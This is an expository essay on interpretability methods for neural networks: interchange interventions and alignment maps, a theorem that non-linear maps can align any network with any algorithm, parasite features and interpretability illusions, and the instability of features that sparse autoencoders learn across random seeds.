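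Suppose an algorithm has one intermediate variable $v$. On an input $x$, it computes $v = f(x)$ and then the output $g(x, v)$. In an interchange intervention, we run the algorithm on a base input $b$ but give $v$ the value it has on a source input $s$, so the output is $g(b, f(s))$.

To do the same in a network, we have to decide what corresponds to $v$. For this we use an alignment map $\varphi$, a one-to-one function that rewrites a layer's vector $h$ as another list of equally many numbers. We assign some of these numbers, $u$, to the variable and leave the rest, $r$, unassigned:

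$$\varphi(h) = (u, r).$$

If $\varphi$ leaves the vector as it is, $u$ consists of the activations of whole units. If $\varphi$ rotates the vector, $u$ gives its position along certain directions. In either case, we run the network on both inputs, combine the source's $u$ with the base's $r$, translate the result back into activations, and let the later layers continue from there. If $N$ stands for what the later layers output, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under $\varphi$ when

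$$N\big(\varphi^{-1}(u_s, r_b)\big) = g(b, f(s)) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } s,$$

and some rule reads the value of $v$ off $u$. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs for which the two outputs agree. If the algorithm has several variables, we also swap them together, taking each from a different source if we like.

The small hand-built network for hierarchical equality passes this test for the both-equalities algorithm, and we don't need to rotate anything. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the activations of the two first-layer units that check the first pair, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ for those that check the second. The four units of the second layer then compute

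$$\max(0,\ p_1+p_2-q_1-q_2),\quad \max(0,\ q_1+q_2-p_1-p_2),\quad p_1+p_2,\quad q_1+q_2,$$

and the output unit gives them weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 before it applies ReLU.

In the base input, (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input, (0, 0, 0, 1), the first pair matches. The first layer's activations are (1, 0, 0, 0) for the base and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the source. If we copy the first two activations from the source into the base, we get (0, 0, 0, 0), and the network outputs 0, which means "yes". The algorithm also changes its answer to "yes", because both pairs now count as matching.

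Every other swap works too. The later layers depend only on the sums $p_1+p_2$ and $q_1+q_2$, each of which is 0 if the objects match and 1 if they differ. The output is 0 when the sums are equal and 0.01 when they are not, as the algorithm requires.

These swaps only put the first layer into states that ordinary inputs also produce. Each pair of units can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and all nine combinations of the two pairs occur without a swap. For instance, the network also produces the vector (0, 0, 0, 0) when its input is (0, 0, 1, 1). The later layers therefore process the vector after a swap just as they do in normal operation.

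The first-object algorithm fails on the same layer whatever alignment map we choose, because the layer has the same activations for the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Swapping any part of these activations between the two inputs leaves the network's output at "yes". But in the algorithm, replacing the first object of (0, 0, 0, 0) with a 1 makes the first pair differ, so the output changes to "no".

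In trained networks, researchers have to search for the alignment map. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, fixes how many numbers to assign to each variable, then adjusts the map by gradient descent to make the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The algorithm's answers serve as training data for the map, and the researchers measure IIA on swaps not used in training.

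### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues summarize their result by saying that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. The theorem itself is narrower. The algorithm and the network must solve the same task, so a network that translates French does not turn out to be sorting lists. Given such a pair, the theorem guarantees an alignment map with perfect IIA under five assumptions:

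1. We can list all possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different vectors in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one vector from which the network would produce it, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
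5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. The second can fail because ReLU discards information, and it does fail for the hand-built network. But Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with random real-valued weights. They also fed 1,280,000 random inputs to a network trained on hierarchical equality, and no two produced the same vector. Nine repetitions with other random inputs gave the same result.

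The theorem as stated still does not cover that trained network, because its inputs can be any real numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which cannot be listed one after another. A real computer can represent only finitely many inputs, which would satisfy the first assumption, but it can also represent only finitely many vectors, and the proof requires an unlimited supply of them. This probably matters little in practice, since a layer with sixteen units can be in vastly more states than anyone will ever test.

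### The proof on a network with two inputs

A small example shows where the alignment map comes from. A network receives two bits, $a$ and $b$, and has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its hidden layer has two units, which copy the bits. The network outputs 1 if the two activations differ by more than one half, and 0 otherwise.

We could say that the network compares two bits. But somebody could claim that it runs a different algorithm, which first computes $v$ = "$a$ or $b$" and then outputs 1 if $v$ is 1 and the two bits are not both 1. This algorithm also gives the right answer for every input, although nothing in the hidden layer computes "$a$ or $b$".

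To make the claim pass the test, let $u$ be the value of $v$ and let $r$ be a number that identifies the input. Two possible values of $v$ and four inputs make eight combinations, four of which occur when the network runs normally. The other four arise only when we swap in a value from another input. For these, we choose vectors that the hidden layer never produces, based on the output they lead to.

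| Base input | Value of $v$ | Occurs normally | Output of the algorithm | Vector assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0, 0 | 1 | no | 1 | (2, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 0 | no | 0 | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | 0 | no | 0 | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | no | 0 | (4, 4) |

Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). In the algorithm, $v$ changes from 0 to 1 and the output becomes 1. In the network, we combine the source's value of $v$ with the base's identity, look up the combination in the fifth row, and set the hidden layer to (2, 0). The activations differ by 2, so the network also outputs 1. The outputs match in the same way for all sixteen pairs of base and source, so IIA is perfect. No swap uses the remaining points of the plane, so we can match them in any one-to-one way to complete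 the alignment map.

The general proof does much the same for each layer of the network in turn. Because there are more real numbers than inputs, we can choose an alignment map under which each number in the rewritten vector identifies the state the layer was in. We can then work out a variable's value from just the number assigned to it. The number left over in each layer records everything earlier, like the notebook in Chalmers's construction.

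Swaps produce combinations of numbers that never occur together in a normal run. Each combination still determines what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, some vector makes the network produce that output. Small changes to this vector do not change the output, so infinitely many nearby vectors produce it too, enough to assign each combination a different unused vector.

In the two-bit example, we took the answers for the last four rows from the algorithm, not the network, and wrote them into the alignment map. We had no such freedom with the hand-built network, because every swap led to a state for which the network already had a response, and that response was correct. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires complete knowledge of the network's hidden states and of what follows from each.

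### What happened when researchers trained the maps

Even if a map exists, it may be impossible to find by training on a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on hierarchical equality with three kinds of alignment map. The first assigned whole units to variables. The second was linear and could rotate the layer's vector. The third was a reversible neural network with ten layers, which could transform the activations in complicated, nonlinear ways. They trained the maps on 1,280,000 swaps and tested them on 10,000 others.

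With linear maps, the scores for the both-equalities and left-equality algorithms fell substantially in the network's third layer. One would normally conclude that the network handles these variables early and that they are hard to manipulate afterwards. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in every layer. So where the network appeared to compute the equalities depended on the kind of map.

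In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would learn. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in the second pair and in at least one other pair. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, then answers yes if either is true. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third pair matches, then answers yes if both are true. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate results in specific units of its second layer, and another to do the same for the second algorithm.

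With linear maps, the first network's second layer matched its own algorithm perfectly and the rival algorithm about 75 percent of the time. For the other network, the rival's score was about 65 percent. With non-linear maps, the gap between the two algorithms almost disappeared for the first network, and both scored perfectly for the other. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on ordinary networks, because here we know which algorithm training put into each network, and we still could not identify it from a nearly perfect score.

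Untrained networks also scored well. On hierarchical equality, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 percent. As training proceeded, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores. The theorem does not apply to the untrained network, which does not solve the task and so violates the fifth assumption. Its high score suggests that flexible maps are a problem in more cases than the theorem covers.

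The result was even clearer with language models. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes with saved copies from many stages of training. In the task, known as indirect object identification, the model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and it has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single intermediate variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

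Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet randomly initialized models of every size reached perfect IIA with non-linear maps. The two smaller models could also be matched to the algorithm after training, though less well. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect scores throughout training.

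A perfect IIA in an untrained model does not make the algorithm a strict abstraction of the model. Swapping an input with itself leaves the activations unchanged under any alignment map, so the model gives its original answer, which is often wrong. The score does not reflect these errors because two randomly drawn inputs are almost never the same. Sutter and colleagues report a model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA, which is easy to do, and a large gap between the two is a good reason for suspicion.

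Two more results limit what the theorem means in practice. Accuracy for the first-object algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, including the non-linear ones, even though a perfect map should exist. To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured the map's accuracy on its own training examples. It did not exceed 55 percent with the full training set, but it exceeded 99 percent with only 1,000 examples. The map could therefore memorize a small number of swaps, but the reversible network was probably too small to memorize the full set.

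Measurements of the activations suggest why the first-object algorithm is so much harder to map than the others. The trained network places inputs close together if they agree on both equalities. In the first layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs averaged about 0.0006, compared with 0.011 for inputs that disagree on at least one equality. By the third layer, these distances were 0.0003 and 0.015. A map for the first-object algorithm has to distinguish between inputs with almost identical activations, whereas a map for the equalities only has to separate groups that are already apart. So although the theorem applies equally to all algorithms, training makes some of them much easier to find in the network than others.

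The other limit is that the training and test sets in the main experiment on indirect object identification shared names, though no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had presumably learned how to handle particular names, while the trained model treats different names in a similar way. The perfect score in untrained models is therefore much less troubling, since a researcher who tests with new names would not be misled by it. Testing on new inputs does not solve the problem for the networks that had learned a known algorithm, because the rival's score remained high there.

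### Why Geiger and colleagues accept the result

Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's because it meets the kind of requirements that Chalmers and others added in reply to him. The alignment map gives the correct result for every swap, including those that never occur in a normal run, and each variable has its own number that we can change separately. Geiger and colleagues think the problem plausibly affects all of philosophers' earlier causal accounts of implementation.

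In their account, a network implements an algorithm if we can rewrite its variables using some permitted translation and then group the new variables to obtain the algorithm. They are inclined not to make this definition stricter, although they could limit the permitted translations to linear ones, to those that produce "natural" variables, or to those that fit an independent theory of what the network's states represent.

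Their reason comes from an interventionist view of explanation, which James Woodward and others have defended. On this view, we explain something by finding what makes a difference to it, so that we can predict what would happen if things were different and, in principle, control the outcome. An elaborate alignment map meets this standard, because with it we can manipulate the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts, and we can change each variable without disturbing the others, in any order. If we want control, we have no reason to object to such a map. In their view, the contrary intuition amounts only to the point that a true claim about implementation can still be a poor explanation.

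They also compare the theorem to results that people usually welcome. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If so, we can infer from a thermostat's or an animal's success at something that it has a certain kind of internal structure. These results don't restrict how the structure maps onto the system either.

This position is consistent, but the control it offers is less impressive than it sounds. In the two-bit example, we make the network output 1 on the base (0, 0) by setting the hidden layer to (2, 0), which we picked because it leads to an output of 1. Someone who had never thought of "$a$ or $b$" could do the same with a list of vectors that lead to 1 and a list of vectors that lead to 0. Saying that the network implements the algorithm therefore adds nothing to the theorem's assumptions that the network solves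 the task, keeps different inputs apart, and can be made to produce each output. Geiger and colleagues could accept this too, but then almost everything researchers hope to learn from an interpretation has to come from a further condition. The one they favour is that the algorithm should help predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

They argue that the difficulty of finding the maps gives some support to their distinction, and write that even reversible neural networks could not learn them. That is true for the first-object algorithm, but the reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the equality algorithms and for indirect object identification. The difficulty of finding a map therefore does not reliably rule out the wrong algorithms.

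As with Putnam's rock, allowing every mapping leaves far too many correct interpretations, but none of them is user-relative. Choice enters only when someone restricts which mappings are allowed.

### Whether linear maps avoid the problem

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps. This would rule out the trick in the proof, because a linear map cannot send each unwanted combination to a vector of our choosing. The experiments also give this restriction some support. Linear maps distinguished between the two networks with known algorithms. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the largest non-linear map scored high from the start.

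Sutter and colleagues say that results like this incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of their activation space, but they admit that they cannot make this a formal argument. A test that uses only linear maps already assumes the hypothesis, so it is hard to see how it could confirm it. In some cases the linear map also scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss what a network encodes in other ways, but allowing all maps makes the test uninformative.

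The linear restriction would be a mistake for some networks. Geiger and colleagues mention a study by Róbert Csordás and others, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the order of magnitude, so the same symbol in two positions lay along the same line at different scales. As a result, no linear subspace contains just the symbol in the second position. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model has been shown to encode a causal variable non-linearly, although some of its features need several dimensions. The linear restriction may therefore exclude few of the encodings that such models actually use.

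It may also admit things that are not. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described what they called an interpretability illusion, in which an intervention on a linear subspace changes the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. A hidden layer with three units is enough to illustrate the idea. On an input $x$, let the units have the activations

$$h = (x,\ x,\ 0), \qquad \text{and let the output be}\quad h_1 + 2h_3.$$

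The network outputs $x$ through the first unit. The second unit also contains $x$, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The third unit could influence the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we intervene on the direction halfway between the second and third units. Replacing the base's position along this direction with the source's adds 2 to both units, which changes the vector from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 3, 2). The output is $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, just as if the input had been 5. The same calculation works for any two numbers, so the direction has a perfect IIA as the place where the network stores $x$, even though the first unit, which normally carries $x$ to the output, keeps its old value.

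Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that this may not be a fundamental problem. Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how Makelov and colleagues evaluated their results. They also argue that an intervention is not wrong in itself because it uses directions that have no effect on the output.

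The three-unit network supports their point. The direction halfway between the first and second units also includes the unit that nothing depends on. If we replace the base's position along this direction with the source's, the vector becomes (5, 5, 0), the same vector that an input of 5 produces, so including the unused unit causes no problem here. The other direction is suspicious because replacing the position along it activates a unit that is otherwise always 0 and makes the first unit inconsistent with the other two.

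Whether we should reject that direction depends on what counts as an intervention on $x$. If an intervention is any operation that makes the output respond as though $x$ had changed, both directions pass. If it must act through the pathway that the network normally uses, only the direction that includes the first unit passes. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues thought the verdict depends on the definition of causality, and that Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Luigi Gresele and Sebastian Weichwald made the same point in 2025. The more permissive definition risks being circular. If we count an operation as an intervention on a variable only because it has the effect that our algorithm predicts, no experiment can show that the algorithm is wrong. The stricter definition avoids this, but it requires us to already know the network's normal pathways, which the experiment was supposed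 to reveal.

### Parasite features

In the three-unit network, the misleading direction at least involves $x$, a concept the network does use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a worse case, in which a linear map makes a model appear to follow a rule it doesn't have.

Their thought experiment starts from a normal English language model, which continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". A direction in the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They imagine a copy of the model with one extra unit, whose activation is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

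A researcher now tests the absurd hypothesis that the gender of the subject decides whether the verb is plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The alignment map uses the direction halfway between the additional unit and the direction for number. Suppose the position along the number direction is −0.5 for singular subjects and +0.5 for plural ones, and the model produces a plural verb whenever that position is positive. Take a sentence about a man as the base and one about a woman as the source. Before the swap, the base has −1 for gender and −0.5 for number. Swapping the position along the combined direction adds 1 to both, which gives 0 for gender and +0.5 for number, so the model continues with "are". If the sentence about the woman is the base and the one about the man is the source, the model continues with "is". The verb seems to depend on the subject's gender,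 although the model does not use gender to choose the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and define it in terms of two directions. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. Formally, a unit vector $d$ is discriminative for a property if, for some threshold $\delta > 0$,

$$\langle d, h \rangle > \delta \ \text{ whenever the input has the property, and } \ \langle d, h \rangle < -\delta \ \text{ whenever it does not},$$

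where $\langle d, h \rangle$ is the position of the vector $h$ along $d$. A steering direction satisfies the same kind of condition for the output. If the position along it is above some threshold, the model behaves in one way, and if it is below the negative of that threshold, the model behaves in the other. In the example, the additional unit gives the discriminative direction and grammatical number gives the steering direction. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it combines two such directions that are causally independent of each other in the model, and so makes the property appear to control the behaviour.

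The definition depends heavily on what "causally independent" means. Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that this is hard to define for a deep network, where almost everything is connected to almost everything else. They use the term informally and propose two conditions that they think should generally be sufficient, one of which requires independence at the level of the data. In real models, someone defending an interpretation can therefore always claim that the two directions are connected in some way that the conditions don't capture.

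Parasite features differ from the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. There, the unit that changed the output was inactive on all normal inputs, so one could detect the problem by checking whether an intervention activates a normally inactive unit. The direction for grammatical number, however, is always active, and after the swap in the example it has the normal value for a plural subject. The reply by Wu and colleagues is also less persuasive here. Whether an unusual pathway for $x$ counts as representing $x$ may be a matter of definition, but the model plainly has no rule that women take plural verbs.

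A careful researcher could notice a weakness in the example. Without any intervention, the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", but the proposed algorithm requires "are". Swapping between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the model and the algorithm still disagree. In the simplified version with singular subjects, the map is therefore right for only three of the four combinations of base and source. But if the false algorithm also gave the right answers on unmodified inputs, checking those answers would not show that it was false.

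Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search finds parasite features in real language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. The maps they used were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also found unexpected steering directions, such as one that adds a constant to the results of arithmetic problems. Such directions matter because a parasite feature requires only a steering direction and another direction that happens to distinguish the inputs. Large models contain many directions that distinguish inputs, since they retain much information about their inputs even when the task doesn't require it.

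Testing with new words exposed the maps for untrained Pythia models, but it would probably not help in the gender example. The additional unit responds to every feminine subject and the number direction works for every verb, so the map would work just as well on new nouns. A better test would be to change only the additional unit, because this does not affect the verb. In the imagined model, we know which unit to change because Sutter, Yao and colleagues put it there. In an ordinary language model, a researcher who has found a single direction with a high IIA would first have to discover that it consists of two, and a direction can be split into two others in infinitely many ways.

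## Whether a network has one correct set of features

A researcher who suspects that a direction is a mixture of two others needs a way to tell which directions the network uses. The network itself may not determine the answer, because we can sometimes replace all of a layer's axes without changing what the network does.

### Changing the axes and undoing the change

Suppose a network's middle layer has two units, which hold the temperature at noon, $n$, and at midnight, $m$. The output is $3n + m$. On a day with 20 degrees at noon and 10 at midnight, the layer's vector is (20, 10) and the output is 70.

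Now build a second network whose middle units hold the average of the two temperatures, $s = (n+m)/2$, and their difference, $d = n - m$. Since $3n + m = 4s + d$, the second network gives the same output if its last weights are 4 and 1 instead of 3 and 1. On the same day, its vector is (15, 10) and its output is again 70. In general, if $h$ is a layer's vector, $W$ the next layer's weights and $R$ any invertible matrix, then

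$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh.$$

We can look inside each network and see what its units hold. But someone who calls the two temperatures "the features" of the first network usually means more than that its units hold them. We could instead describe everything that network does using the average of the two temperatures and the difference between them.

This freedom mostly disappears if the network applies a non-linear function to each unit separately. Suppose both networks apply ReLU to their middle layer, and take one day with −1 degree at both times and another with −6 at noon and 4 at midnight. The first network's layer becomes (0, 0) on the first day and (0, 4) on the second, so its outputs are 0 and 4. The second network's vectors are (−1, 0) and (−1, −10) before ReLU, which turns both into (0, 0). Its output is therefore the same on both days, whatever the later weights are, so it can't match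 the first network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention the changes that remain harmless. We can reorder the units, and with ReLU we can multiply a unit's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number.

Much of the research on features in transformers concerns the residual stream, a vector that no such function acts on directly. Each layer adds its results to this vector. Later layers normalize it, usually by dividing it by a measure of its length, and then take weighted sums of it. A rotation leaves the length unchanged, so we can still rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the weights, but we can't stretch it more in one direction than in another. Some models also subtract the average activation from every unit. That singles out the direction in which all units are equal, but we can still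 rotate everything perpendicular to it.

The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, can favour certain axes even if the network's arithmetic doesn't. Plain gradient descent follows the slope of the error, which stays the same however we rotate the axes. Adam, a common choice for language models, rescales the step for each weight separately. If the slope for two weights is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same slope becomes (5, 0), the first step changes only the first weight and follows the slope exactly. Two networks that start as rotations of each other will therefore stop being so when trained with Adam.

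All of these effects single out individual units or a few directions unrelated to concepts. But individual units often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so these axes are usually not the ones researchers want.

### What a network's predictions determine

Two separately trained networks will not have the same units, but under certain conditions their vectors must be closely related. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved a result of this kind in 2021. It applies to networks whose last step compares a vector $f(x)$ for the input with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ a possible next word, and the model gives $y$ the probability

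$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Suppose a second model, with vectors $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$, gives every word the same probability after every text. If we divide the probability of $y$ by that of a fixed reference word $y_0$, the sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big) = \tilde f(x)\cdot\big(\tilde g(y)-\tilde g(y_0)\big).$$

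Each word gives one such equation. If the vectors have $d$ dimensions, and we can find $d$ words whose differences from $y_0$ are linearly independent in both models, we can solve for $f(x)$ and get $f(x) = A\tilde f(x)$, where $A$ is the same invertible matrix for every text. So if a linear decoder can read a concept off one model's last vector, a linear decoder can also read it off the other model's.

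In 2024, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues relaxed the condition on the word vectors. They also showed that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

But $A$ can be any invertible matrix, so these theorems give no reason to prefer noon and midnight to average and difference. They also cover only the last vector before the output, and they require two models to output identical probabilities, which separately trained models never do in practice.

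Since $A$ can change angles, two directions at right angles in one model may be nearly parallel in the other. In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch tried to remove this ambiguity by choosing an inner product, the rule by which we measure lengths and angles. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to be at right angles. Their proposal uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary:

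$$\langle g, g' \rangle = g^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}g'.$$

If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $B$, then $\Sigma$ becomes $B\Sigma B^{\top}$ and $B$ cancels out, so these angles no longer depend on the axes. However, other inner products would also put independent concepts at right angles. Choosing the angles also doesn't determine the directions, because rotating a set of perpendicular directions gives another perpendicular set.

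These results don't explain why concepts should lie along directions at all. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied this with two concepts, shape and colour. They compared the direction that leads from circles to squares among red objects with the corresponding direction among blue ones. If the cosine of the angle between them, $\alpha$, is 1, then shape has a single direction. For a simple network without non-linear functions, they calculated the value that $\alpha$ approaches during training:

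$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ measures how much the inputs vary with the particular combination of shape and colour, relative to how much they vary with shape alone, and $\nu_y$ measures the same for the answers the network has to learn. If the network has to report shape and colour separately, $\nu_y$ is 0 and the directions become parallel. If $\nu_x$ is 1 and $\nu_y$ is 1/4, $\alpha_\infty$ is only 1/3.

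Non-linear functions tend to make the directions less parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this on 18 bilingual concepts, such as the step from English to Spanish, in the language model Gemma 4. When they switched off the non-linear function just before the activations they measured, the directions became more parallel for all 18 concepts. For 17 of them, a linear decoder did at least as well on new examples as it had with the function on.

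Whether a given concept has a consistent direction therefore depends on the data and the task, not on the researcher. However, Yang and colleagues had to specify shape and colour in advance, and their theory does not cover which concepts a researcher should look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder picks directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the usual design as

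$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the vector $h$ into a longer list of coefficients $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining coefficient by its direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. A "feature" of an SAE is such a direction together with its coefficient. Training minimizes

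$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes the use of many features. In an early version, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients, known as the L1 penalty. The widely used TopK version needs no such penalty, because it simply keeps the $k$ largest coefficients.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can pick out particular directions. Suppose a layer's vectors always point in one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. A dictionary of these directions can describe a vector of length 1 with a single coefficient of 1. With a dictionary of the two axes and their opposites, the vector at 120 degrees would need coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. The L1 penalty therefore favours the three directions, and rotating them would increase the loss.

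But if the vectors pointed equally often in every direction in the plane, every rotation of a dictionary would have the same loss. The random starting weights would then determine which rotation the SAE learned.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose tested how much depends on these starting weights. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth layer of the small model Pythia 160M. They used the same eight billion words and word fragments in the same order for both SAEs, and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

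The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to make the total similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42 percent of the features met both conditions, and only 30 percent did for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for the small model, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the others.

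Some of these unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted well where the feature would be active. Its closest partner in the second SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, so someone who had trained only the second SAE would have missed the country-name feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

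Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on the language model GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. Their test was more lenient because it compared only decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
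|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAEs that reconstructed the activations best were the least stable, which matters because people often choose an SAE by its reconstruction error. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap between reconstruction and stability when they trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the language model Gemma 2. An SAE trained on 5 million activation vectors reconstructed the activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2 percent of their features matched closely. Between SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million vectors, 29 percent matched closely.

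Changing the size of the dictionary can alter the features too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others could replace its existing features, describing the same information in finer detail. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of another SAE, which often split a feature into several others, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a larger dictionary doesn't just add features that a smaller one missed, and its features aren't necessarily the smallest units.

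In the same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used a language model to describe the features and automatically scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers. A random transformer still gives different words different vectors, so an SAE can presumably find directions that respond to particular words, and these are easy to describe. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned the feature in training.

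Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-2 and also measured stability. Descriptions of features from the random model could still score highly, but far fewer of its features reappeared with other seeds. Stability is therefore the better check, at least for telling a trained network from a random one.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Much of the theory behind SAEs comes from older research on how to describe signals as sums of a few components. Even with a fixed dictionary, there may be several ways to describe a vector. If the dictionary contains directions along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then

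$$(2,1) = 2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0,1) = 1\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,1).$$

The standard way to rule out two descriptions of the same vector is to look at the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark is greater than $2k$, no vector has two different descriptions with at most $k$ features each. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the spark in this example is at most 3. The condition can therefore guarantee uniqueness only for descriptions with a single feature, and both descriptions here use two. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is too hard in practice, so researchers rely on conditions that are easier to check.

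*Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistent features, uses the spark condition to argue that TopK SAEs can be unique. Any two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features, if reconstruction is perfect, the dictionary meets the spark condition, and the data cover enough combinations of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions that work even when the number of features is unknown. Such results mostly assume that activations are sums of a few directions from a fixed set. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the field starts from a particular model of how the data arise.

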